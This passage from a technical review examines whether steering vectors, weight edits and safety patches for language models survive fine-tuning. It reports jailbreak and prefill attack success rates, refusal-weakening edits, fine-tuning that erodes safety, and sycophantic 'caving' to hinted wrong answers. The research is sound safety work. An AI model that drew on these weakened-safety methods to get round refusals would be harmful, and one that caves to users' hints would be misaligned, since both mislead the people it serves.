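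They trained Llama 2 7B Chat in this way with a rank-128 LoRA. The training vectors came from contrasts between bad concepts such as crime and harmless ones such as tennis. Their strength varied at random and could be positive or negative, and some batches had no vector. A fixed offset in the base model couldn't cancel such varied vectors, so the model had to become less sensitive to them.

They then added a separate harmlessness vector and measured how often attacks succeeded. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

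| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success (%) | Prefill success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| After KL training | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| After KL training | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.75, the trained and original models had the same attack success rates, so the training didn't cancel the safety effect. Steering lowered the trained model's MT-Bench score by 1.46 points and the original's by 1.86. At a strength of 0.5, the losses were 0.20 and 0.48. Training the base model therefore offset some of the damage to ordinary answers, but far from all of it at the higher strength.

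The reduced side effects carried over to a vector with a different purpose, countering sycophancy. At a given strength of this vector, the same trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did and was correct more often.

These results fit the idea that a base model learns to cancel steering mainly on prompts like those in its training data. But a customer's fine-tuning data may well include the prompts on which the add-on is supposed to act. KL-then-steer provides no protection in such cases, for example when a customer trains a support chatbot on replies blunter than the politeness add-on would allow.

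### Steering during training doesn't always teach resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detection models were trained mostly with concept vectors in their hidden states, and they became easier to steer. On factual questions, new vectors steering towards a wrong answer succeeded more often in all five models tested. The average success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

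This is compatible with the derivation, because a base model learns to cancel an add-on only if the add-on's contribution makes the training loss worse. Here, the training rewarded the models for reporting a vector and naming its concept, so answering as if the vector were absent would not have lowered the loss.

Part of the increase comes from better fluency. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, and an incoherent response rarely contains the target answer. The trained version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged its safety. Without steering, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. The experiment doesn't show whether vectors extracted before the training still work after it, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa extracted new ones for each version of a model.

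### Reusing HeadEdit after preference tuning

In a more direct test, He and colleagues trained each of their three models with DPO, using LoRA, and then applied HeadEdit with the same subspace, rank, strength and token position they had chosen for the original model.

Accuracy rose in six of nine settings and fell in three. The last column shows how much HeadEdit had improved the original model.

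| Behaviour | Model | DPO alone (%) | DPO with old HeadEdit (%) | Change (points) | Change on original model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 66.4 | +7.2 | +9.1 |
| Tool use | Gemma 3 4B | 54.0 | 55.8 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Tool use | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6 | 68.7 | +7.1 | +3.8 |
| Refusals | Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 68.6 | −1.1 | +11.0 |
| Refusals | Gemma 3 4B | 80.0 | 76.0 | −4.0 | +4.6 |
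| Refusals | Llama 3.2 3B | 79.7 | 85.7 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 59.1 | +6.1 | +9.3 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | 31.5 | 38.9 | +7.4 | +5.6 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 58.5 | −2.5 | +6.7 |

The average gain fell by about half, from 6.1 points on the original models to 3.1 after DPO, but individual results varied widely. The edit against over-refusal lost all its benefit on Qwen and Gemma, while on Llama it offset the accuracy lost during DPO.

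Some side effects appeared only after fine-tuning. The refusal edit hadn't changed how many unsafe requests the original Qwen model refused, but it raised the DPO version's compliance with such requests from 25.0% to 38.6%. A developer who relied on the original safety test would have missed this. The edit also reduced tool use more after fine-tuning. It cut the share of necessary tool calls that Qwen made from 99.6% to 73.8%, a bigger drop than the original model's fall to 80.9%.

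HeadEdit's effect on Gemma's refusals seems to have reversed. It made the original model answer more harmless requests, but it made the DPO version answer fewer, 78.6% instead of 84.7%. The accuracy figures don't establish the cause. DPO could have changed the sign of the hidden state's component in the stored subspace, as in the (−1, 3) example, or a shift in the base's logits could have made the old strength unsuitable.

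He and colleagues also tested whether HeadEdit just repeats DPO's changes. The two methods' corrections to the logits had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 for Qwen and 0.29 for Gemma. Yet the original model's few coordinates in the HeadEdit subspace explained 57% of the variation in DPO's changes on new prompts for Qwen and 43% for Gemma. Both methods therefore seem to use related information about the prompt but turn it into different token scores. That may be why applying both often helped.

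DPO used the same training pairs as HeadEdit, so both targeted the same behaviour. Fine-tuning on legal documents or medical notes could change the hidden states in quite different ways. The experiment shows that an old subspace can still work, with some failures, after one closely related kind of fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about unrelated training.

Stickland and colleagues found less benefit from combining the two approaches. Their DPO data included the harmlessness examples they had used to make the steering vector. On the DPO-tuned Llama 2 model, a weak vector reduced jailbreak success from 14.3% to 13.4%, and a stronger one didn't reduce it further. Prefill attack success rose from 78% to 80%, or one more success in 50 requests. They suggest that DPO had already provided most of the vector's possible benefit.

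### Moving steering vectors between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested steering vectors on several versions of the same model. They trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning.

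They then moved vectors between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics models of the same size and family. Here "base" means a model before instruction tuning. In the table, 1 means the vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and 0 means they didn't help at all.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
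| From instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| From maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Moving a vector from a base model to its instruction-tuned version most closely resembles reusing an old vector after fine-tuning. Those transfers kept 0.94, 0.55 and 0.74 of the possible gain. Transfers from base to mathematics models kept only 0.36 and 0.32, perhaps because specialised training changes the relevant hidden states more.

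Of the 14 transfers, 13 helped, but the average gain was only 0.37 of what the recipient model gained from its own vectors. The other transfer, from the 7B mathematics model to the 7B instruction-tuned model, made the recipient worse by about a third of what its own vectors would have added. Because these figures are relative to each recipient's own gain, 0.94 for one model can represent fewer percentage points than 0.55 for another.

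Some of the benefit may not depend on well-matched hidden states. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three-quarters of that vector's gain. A vector that works partly by promoting a good opening token could keep working after a lot of drift, provided it still promotes that token. Safety behaviours that depend on distinguishing one request from another may transfer less well.

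### Scorers and logit offsets on a different base

Mudgal and colleagues took two prefix scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS and attached them, without retraining, to larger models from the same family. One scorer rated length and the other rated helpfulness and harmlessness. When used to choose among blocks of text, both did about as well as best-of-K.

They also attached the helpfulness and harmlessness scorer to a version of PaLM 2-XXS that they had fine-tuned with DPO. With eight candidates per block, this combination had a similar win rate and KL divergence to the original model with 32. DPO accounted for about half of the divergence. With four candidates, the old scorer did about as well as choosing the best of four complete responses from the DPO model.

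That is direct evidence that a scorer can stay useful after its base changes, but the test was fairly easy. DPO optimised the same reward that the scorer predicted. Choosing among blocks also tolerates more scorer error than adjusting logits, because the new base writes every candidate and the scorer only has to rank them correctly. In token-by-token steering, the size of each score matters too, and an outdated scorer could change the logits too much.

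Most of the evidence on logit offsets comes from base models that had not been fine-tuned. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues steered untuned Llama 2 models. They also steered one proprietary base, GPT-3.5, which was already a tuned chat model. That offset supplied recent news, so the test doesn't show whether an offset for politeness or safety would still work on a base model trained against it.

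When Chijiwa and colleagues applied their reward model to larger or newer pretrained models, it performed about as well as the expert and anti-expert formula but used one extra model instead of two. In one example, a reward model trained with Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3 8B on an arithmetic problem. The unsteered 8B model answered 18, while the steered version worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 21. This shows that an add-on that takes text as input can transfer a problem-solving method to a model it wasn't trained with.

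Chijiwa and colleagues also tried keeping the reward model's scores closer to uniform during training. This made the reward model less accurate on its own, but the steered models did no worse and sometimes did better. The best strength for this constraint varied with the task and the model, so they don't yet consider the method practical. The results suggest that one way to make an add-on more portable is to limit its learning to what the new base model needs from it.

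Side networks are probably affected by the same drift as HeadEdit and steering vectors, because they also read hidden states. A side network that reads many layers might average out small changes, or it might depend on details that fine-tuning disturbs. The results for HeadEdit and steering vectors don't show which happens, because both methods use a few fixed directions, while a side network combines its inputs nonlinearly.

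### Refitting and who controls the add-on

A developer with access to the fine-tuned model can often refit the add-on. Glass and colleagues prefer applying the steering vector at run time to writing it into the weights, partly because the developer can recompute it after fine-tuning. They also advise companies that offer fine-tuning of steered models to retest the models' behaviour afterwards.

The work needed after fine-tuning depends on the add-on. For HeadEdit, the developer runs a few hundred pairs of completions through the fine-tuned model to find a new subspace, and searches again for the strength. A prefix scorer must be retrained on the fine-tuned model's responses or token probabilities. An expert and anti-expert don't need new hidden states or predictions from the fine-tuned model, but the developer may have to adjust their strength.

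Anyone who runs the weights can leave out a separate add-on, but a provider that runs the add-on controls when it is attached. The provider can keep the add-on off during fine-tuning, so that the base model doesn't learn to cancel it, and then choose a new strength before the customer uses the fine-tuned model. To choose that strength, the provider has to test the behaviour the add-on is meant to control, because the customer's task scores could improve while that behaviour gets worse.

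## Fine-tuning a model whose steering was written into its weights

Steering written into a model's weights comes with every copy of them, so users can't leave it out as they could a separate add-on. But fine-tuning the model trains the same weights that produce the steering.

### Folding a direction into a matrix

In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP both end in a matrix W whose output joins the hidden state. If z is the vector that goes in, the matrix adds Wz. Let d be a direction of length 1 that is associated with short answers. The number dᵀWz measures how far the matrix's output extends along d. To amplify brevity at run time, a program adds a further multiple a of that component:

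Wz + a d(dᵀWz) = (W + a ddᵀW) z.

Both terms are linear in z, so the developer can calculate W′ = W + a ddᵀW once and save it in place of W. The edited model then produces the steered output without any steering code. This is the special case A = a ddᵀ of the equivalence that Adila and colleagues derived for steering after the MLP.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), d is (1, 0) and a is 0.5. Then dᵀW is the first row, and W′ has the rows (1.5, 3) and (0, 1). For z = (1, 1), W adds (3, 1) to the hidden state and W′ adds (4.5, 1). For z = (−1, 0), W adds (−1, 0) and W′ adds (−1.5, 0), which is further from brevity. If the component along d is zero, it stays zero because, as Glass and colleagues note, amplification can't create a feature that isn't already there.

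### Why a constant offset needs a bias

An ordinary steering vector adds the same d for every input z. No change to the weight matrix W can do that, because a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output, where steering requires d. The steering can instead go into the layer's bias, a fixed vector b added after the multiplication to give Wz + b. The developer replaces b with b + d. If the layer has no bias, the developer has to add one, which changes the model's architecture as well as its weights.

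Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added a fixed vector c to the outputs z of selected attention heads before multiplying by the matrix W. Since W(z + c) = Wz + Wc, this also adds a constant offset, which a bias of Wc would reproduce. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains a constant offset directly and adds it to a layer's output.

The bias has to come at the end of the layer, because if a nonlinear function follows it, its effect on the hidden state depends on the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) adds that a bias inside a layer and a steering vector applied after the layer generally receive different gradients, so training them can lead to different changes.

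### A rank-one edit for safety

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used a different weight edit to strengthen refusals:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ.

Here s is a direction, found from 50 pairs, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and w̄ is the average of W's rows. The product w̄ᵀz is the average entry of Wz, so the edit can push the hidden state along s even when Wz has no component along s. The push varies with the input and reverses if the average entry is negative.

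The edit made all nine chat models tested refuse a larger share of harmful instructions. Yi 6B Chat improved most, from 81.3% to 99.5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point or two, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, complied with only 91.4% of harmless instructions, down from 98.6%. An open-weight provider could apply such an edit just before release, but its value would then depend on how users' fine-tuning affects it.

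### Two edits, five models

In a paper accepted at EMNLP 2026, Glass and colleagues tested the durability of two embedded edits on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit amplifies a brevity direction as described above. They chose its strength separately for each layer because a uniform a = 1 tended to produce degenerate text. The other edit weakens the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. This makes a model less safe, but refusal is a convenient test of whether a steered behaviour lasts because it is well studied and easy to measure.

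They then fine-tuned all the weights of each steered model in one of two ways. The SFT runs made one pass over 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of tasks with model-written answers. They estimate that refusals make up about 0.1% of OpenOrca, so roughly 260 of the training examples directly oppose the refusal edit. The RLHF runs made about 420 updates using prompts from HH-RLHF. These runs provided no written refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, which is a weaker signal against the edit. Neither dataset contains much that opposes brevity.

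To measure refusal, they gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, judge whether it declined. To measure brevity, they averaged the length of its answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary. In both cases, preservation is

P = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − steered).

Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of the harmful prompts originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after SFT. Its preservation score is (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so it kept slightly less than half of the steering effect. Its answers averaged 169.8 tokens originally, 85.1 after the brevity edit and 70.2 after SFT. Preservation for brevity is (169.8 − 70.2)/(169.8 − 85.1) = 1.18, which is above 1 because the answers became even shorter during fine-tuning.

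| Model | Refusal rate: original, steered, after SFT | Refusal edit, P after SFT | Refusal edit, P after RLHF | Brevity edit, P after SFT | Brevity edit, P after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97, 0.08, 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96, 0.01, 0.51 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98, 0.04, 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99, 0.12, 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
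| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60, 0.04, 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Both edits survived RLHF almost completely in every model. After SFT, the refusal edit kept between none and 56% of its effect, depending on the model. The brevity edit's mean preservation was 0.73, but no model was close to that average. The three Llamas kept the whole effect or more, Qwen lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's score of 0.29 exaggerates the change, because its answers were already short and grew by only about 10 tokens.

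The Llamas also kept more of the refusal edit than Qwen and SOLAR did. But Glass and colleagues used a more complete version of that edit on the Llamas and a milder, layer-by-layer one on the other two, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the edit.

### Comparing with unsteered models

The preservation formula compares a fine-tuned model with the original, so it counts anything that fine-tuning does on its own as an effect of the steering. Glass and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the five models without steering them first, which allows a fairer comparison.

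SFT barely changed the refusal rates of four unsteered models, so the return of refusals in their steered versions is a real loss of steering. But it raised the unsteered SOLAR model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 60% to 79%. The steered SOLAR model refused 62% after the same training, 17 percentage points less than the unsteered one. The gap was 56 points before training, so about 30% of the steering effect remained, even though the preservation score is −0.04. Calculated this way, average preservation across all five models is about 0.38 instead of 0.31.

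The brevity edit looks less durable when steered models are compared with unsteered models after the same RLHF. RLHF alone shortened the unsteered models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The steered models' answers averaged 59.4 tokens after RLHF, 36.5 fewer than the unsteered models'. The difference before RLHF was 47.1 tokens, so by this measure about 77% of the average effect survived, although the mean preservation score is 1.03. Glass and colleagues don't report how SFT changes answer length in unsteered models, so the Llama models' scores of 1.18 and 1.22 may partly reflect shorter answers in the SFT data.

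The better results after RLHF don't show that RLHF is gentler than SFT in general, because the two setups used different data, and the SFT runs had a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many updates. Glass and colleagues therefore don't compare them formally. Most conditions also had only one training run. The researchers repeated one condition, RLHF on Qwen after the refusal edit, and got refusal rates of 13% to 16% in five runs. These rates varied little, but RLHF barely changed refusal in that model, and SFT runs could vary more.

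### What happened to the edit

One obvious explanation for the lost steering is that fine-tuning simply changed the edited weights back. Glass and colleagues tested this with a vector recovery ratio,

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖),

where the subscripts stand for the fine-tuned, steered and original weights. The length ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix can write along d. If a brevity edit raises it from 1 to 1.5 and fine-tuning lowers it to 1.495, the ratio is −0.005/−0.5, or 0.01, so fine-tuning has undone 1% of the increase. Across the 20 runs, the ratio averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02.

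A vector can change while its length stays the same, so the reversal fraction is a stricter measure than length. It equals −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖², where E is the matrix of changes made by the edit, U is the matrix of changes made by fine-tuning, and ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 100% if fine-tuning exactly cancels the edit. In the experiments it averaged 0.09% and was at most 0.79%.

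Fine-tuning changed how the edited matrices write along d, with an update about 2.9 times as large, relative to the original weights, as along a random direction. But the update hardly pointed back towards the original weights. In the earlier example, the edit added (0.5, 1) to the first row of W. If fine-tuning then adds (0.2, −0.1) to that row, the reversal fraction is (0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1) / ‖E‖² = 0, even though the matrix now writes more along d for some inputs and less for others.

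For the runs with the complete refusal edit, Glass and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the update and the original weights, both taken along d. It averaged 0.071, where 1 would mean that all of the update restored the original pattern. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually nearly perpendicular, so we would expect a value close to zero from an update that had nothing to do with the edit.

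In the SFT runs on refusal, the change along d was also small, on average 2.1% as large as the original weights along d. Even if all of it had gone toward restoring those weights, it could have undone only a small part of a complete edit. More surprisingly, such small changes to the weights brought back about two-thirds of the lost refusals.

### How behaviour can return around an intact edit

The log-odds from earlier sections show how this can happen. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are 3, so it refuses with probability 0.95. An edit to one set of matrices lowers the log-odds by 6, to −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. If fine-tuning then raises the contribution of other parts of the model by 3.5, the log-odds become 0.5 and the probability 0.62. The edit still lowers the log-odds by 6, just as a separate add-on can keep making the same contribution while the base model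 changes. A developer who inspected only the edited direction would find it unchanged and might wrongly conclude that the model still behaved as intended.

Glass and colleagues think something like this happened, but they didn't trace which parts of the models produced the new refusals. Those parts could have existed before fine-tuning or been created by it. Their measurements rule out a simple reversal of the edit in the attention and MLP output matrices, where it was made. The measurements don't cover the matrices that determine what the attention heads attend to, and the reversal fraction wouldn't detect a nonlinear way of undoing the edit.

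They also found no significant correlation between how much of the behaviour returned and how much of the edit fine-tuning reversed (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). But with 20 runs, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.24 to 0.61, so a moderate relationship is still possible. SOLAR after SFT had both the largest return of refusals and the largest reversal of the refusal edit, though that reversal was only 0.79%.

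To explain why some edits last longer, Glass and colleagues also hypothesize that steering degrades more when the training data opposes it. The greater average loss of the refusal edit fits this hypothesis. SOLAR's complete loss of brevity fits less well, because the data contained little that opposed short answers. A proper test would vary the number of refusals in otherwise identical training data and measure whether preservation falls as refusals increase. Glass and colleagues name this experiment as future work.

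They also suspect that the restored behaviour no longer depends on the old steering direction. If so, applying the same edit again wouldn't remove it. They point out that some deliberate defences against steering work this way, but they didn't reapply the edit to their fine-tuned models to check. They expect the edited weights to stay intact under LoRA, which has less freedom to change them, but they tested only full fine-tuning.

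### Fine-tuning only the unedited layers

Research on knowledge editing provides a cleaner test of whether an edit can lose its effect while the edited weights stay the same. Knowledge editing changes a model's answers to particular factual questions by altering weights in a few layers. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training setup.

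In one experiment, researchers edited facts in Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned either all its layers, only the edited layers, or only the other layers. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Llama 2 7B | Success with 100 edits (%) | Success with 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After editing | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 98.0 | 90.6 |
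| Only edited layers fine-tuned | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only unedited layers fine-tuned | 72.0 | 60.3 |

In the last row, the edited layers did not change after the edit, yet many edits stopped working because the unedited layers changed enough to cancel or override them. Before editing, the model already preferred the new answer for 20% of the 100 facts, so the formula of Glass and colleagues gives a preservation of (72 − 20)/(96 − 20), or 0.68.

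Surprisingly, fine-tuning all the layers damaged the edit less than fine-tuning only some of them. Cheng and colleagues offer a plausible but untested explanation: when fewer layers are trainable, each has to change more, which disrupts the edit more. If they are right, a customer who trains only part of a steered model, hoping to preserve the steering, could damage it more than one who trains the whole model.

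When fine-tuning removed an edited fact, the original answer didn't always come back. In one case, an edit had changed the place where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. With behavioural steering, the refusal rate can't reveal this kind of change, because the judge sorts every response into only two categories. The rate could return to its old value even if the model now refused through a different internal mechanism or in different words.

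### Engaging attention heads that already exist

If fine-tuning restores refusals through existing parts of the model, a little training should be enough to bring such parts into use. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports an example of this in a different behaviour. When the prompt for a multiple-choice question hints at a wrong answer, for instance with "I think the answer is B", many chat models abandon a correct answer, which the researchers call caving.

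They started with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, before any instruction tuning, and trained a LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no such hints. They then tested the model in chat format on questions where Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had chosen a suggested wrong answer. Before the LoRA training, the model chose the suggested wrong answer about 22% of the time. After training on three different samples of 200 examples, it did so 86% to 94% of the time. A model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time.

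To find which parts of the model were responsible, they tested eight attention heads they had already identified in Meta's chat model. They replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs from the same question without the hint. In the briefly trained models, this restored the correct answer in 54% to 73% of the cases where the hint had changed it, compared with at most 3% for eight randomly chosen heads. So the brief training mostly made the model use the same heads as the chat model, even though the two had been trained separately.

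Several results suggest that these heads were already usable before the training. Most of the pretrained models followed hints when the question was in plain text instead of chat format. Without any training, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained Llama's rate of choosing the suggested answer from 22% to 69%. Resetting six heads, which only partly overlap with the eight heads above, reversed 53% of the answer changes caused by the added turns. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer raised the rate to 87%, while a random vector of about the same size had no effect.

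Gupta and colleagues also tested six heads linked to caving, again not simply a subset of the eight. In a fully instruction-tuned model, they restored the pretrained weights that control what these heads look for and what they write. The model then chose the suggested answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. If instruction tuning had built the behaviour into those weights, the rate should have dropped. They did not restore the heads' other weights or the rest of the model, so tuning may still have changed what information reaches the heads.

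Part of the large increase comes from the chat format. Without a hint, the pretrained model answered only about 3% of the questions correctly in that format, so a hint could change few correct answers. The 200 examples both taught the model to answer in that format and engaged the heads. The heads played only a modest role when the model wrote free-form answers instead of choosing a letter.

### How far the analogy goes

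Refusals returned in large numbers after Glass and colleagues fine-tuned on SFT data that included roughly 260 refusals, and about 200 examples were enough to engage the heads that Gupta and colleagues studied. In both cases, the starting model had probably already learned most of what the behaviour required, since instruction-tuned models have been trained to refuse and pretrained models follow hints in plain text. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning restored refusals mainly by using existing components.

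But nobody had edited the heads in the pretrained Llama, so training only had to bring them into use in a new format. In the steered models, the edit was still weakening the usual refusal signal, so refusals had to return despite it. The models might have used other existing heads, written a similar signal along a different direction, or learned something new from the refusals in the data. The 200 assistant examples also contained no hints to follow, whereas the refusals in OpenOrca demonstrated the behaviour that returned.

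Researchers could apply the same head-replacement method to the steered models. They would find the heads that produce refusals after SFT, then check whether those heads also contributed to refusals in the original model. If they did, the model already had a way around the edit before fine-tuning. If resetting them had no effect in the original model, SFT gave them a new role.

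## Restoring behaviour after fine-tuning with a reusable module

Fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary task can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this in Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the answers the worst harmfulness rating. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data lowered that share to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

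Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful test requests that the chat version of Llama 3 complied with (its attack success rate) to 75.4%. Two specially aligned versions, which had complied with none of the requests before fine-tuning, rose to 85.7% and 59.6%. The same training did much less damage to two other skills the models had acquired, including answering science questions. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that models also became less safe after training on arithmetic, sentiment labels and code, and treats this as a form of forgetting.

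The damage from fine-tuning depends partly on the training examples. *DataShield* (2026) scores examples by how far they shift the model's hidden states along a direction associated with compliance. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer on several tests than the original chat models. But only someone who controls the training can filter the data. An organisation that downloads a finished model has to repair it afterwards, and if it handles many such models, it will want a repair it can reuse.

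### Adding a safety vector

Task arithmetic treats a behaviour as the difference between two sets of weights. The developer takes an aligned model with weights θ_A and deliberately weakens the safety of a copy, whose weights become θ_D. The difference δ = θ_A − θ_D is a safety vector. To repair a fine-tuned model with weights θ_F, the developer computes

θ_F + γδ,

where γ sets the strength. All three models need the same architecture so that their weights line up one to one.

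Suppose a model has only two weights. The first controls refusals and should be 4, and the second controls the customer's task and should be 5. The aligned model has weights (4, 1) and the weakened copy has (1, 1), so their difference, δ, is (3, 0). Fine-tuning has taught the customer's model the task but weakened its refusals, leaving it at (2, 5). Adding two-thirds of δ gives (4, 5), which restores refusals without affecting the task.

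Now suppose that weakening the copy had also changed its second weight, so that its weights were (1, 4). The safety vector is then (3, −3), and adding two-thirds of it gives (4, 3). This restores normal refusals but undoes half of what fine-tuning taught the model about the task, because fine-tuning had raised the second weight from 1 to 5 and it is now 3.

Halving γ can reduce the harm to the task by more than half. Suppose the task loss is (w₂ − 5)², where w₂ is the second weight. The repair raises this loss to 4 at γ = 2/3. At γ = 1/3 the weights are (3, 4), so the repair restores half as much of the refusal weight but raises the loss only to 1. However, if the task needs the first weight to stay at 2, even a perfectly clean safety vector will interfere with the task.

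### One patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, build their module without a weakened copy and without any training. They run the original aligned model on about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and record the hidden states at the end of each prompt. In every layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. They then change the output matrices of that layer's attention heads and MLP by

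ΔW = λ v(vᵀW).

This is the same operation as the weight edit that amplified brevity. Setting λ = 0.2 increases each matrix's output along v by 20%, so later layers receive a stronger signal that a prompt is harmful. The developer stores the changes as a rank-one LoRA and adds the same file to any model fine-tuned from the original model. The file's values are computed from the original W, so the amplification is only approximate in a model whose W has changed. For a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, finding the directions took one to two minutes on a single V100 GPU.

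Han and Takahashi tested the patch on public models from the Hugging Face hub, using prompts from 15 benchmarks. They set aside about 60% of the prompts for finding directions and scored the models on the rest. In the table, higher is better for every score, and each fine-tuned figure is an average across several models, with the number of models in brackets.

| Family | Version | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on cyber misuse | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
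|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | Original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | Fine-tuned | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | With patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | Original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | Fine-tuned | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | With patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | Original | 64.6 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
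| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | Fine-tuned | 66.0 | 66.6 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | With patch | 67.2 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | Original | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | Fine-tuned | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | With patch | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

The average safety score rose slightly after fine-tuning in two of the four families, and the main problem with the Qwen3 1.7B models was that they refused far more harmless requests. The 4.9-point drop for Llama 3.2 1B is partly an artefact, because Han and Takahashi count the pretrained model from before instruction tuning as one of the eight models. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. The collection also includes models that someone deliberately made less safe, so the averages don't reflect benign fine-tuning alone.

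The patch raised the average safety score in every family, by between about 1 and more than 8 points. It also made models in every family answer fewer harmless requests, so part of the safety gain may come from refusing more often. When all four scores counted equally, the losses slightly outweighed the gains on the 27B models, and three of the eight small Llama models also got worse, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

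The choice of harmless prompts explains some of these side effects. The standard version used exam questions and harmless requests that look suspicious. Subtracting their average makes v point away from the hidden states such prompts produce. Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions and retested two models. For one of the three Llamas that had got worse, the average change went from −1.8 points to +0.5. For a Qwen model, it rose from +0.2 to +2.8, but the gain on harmful requests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

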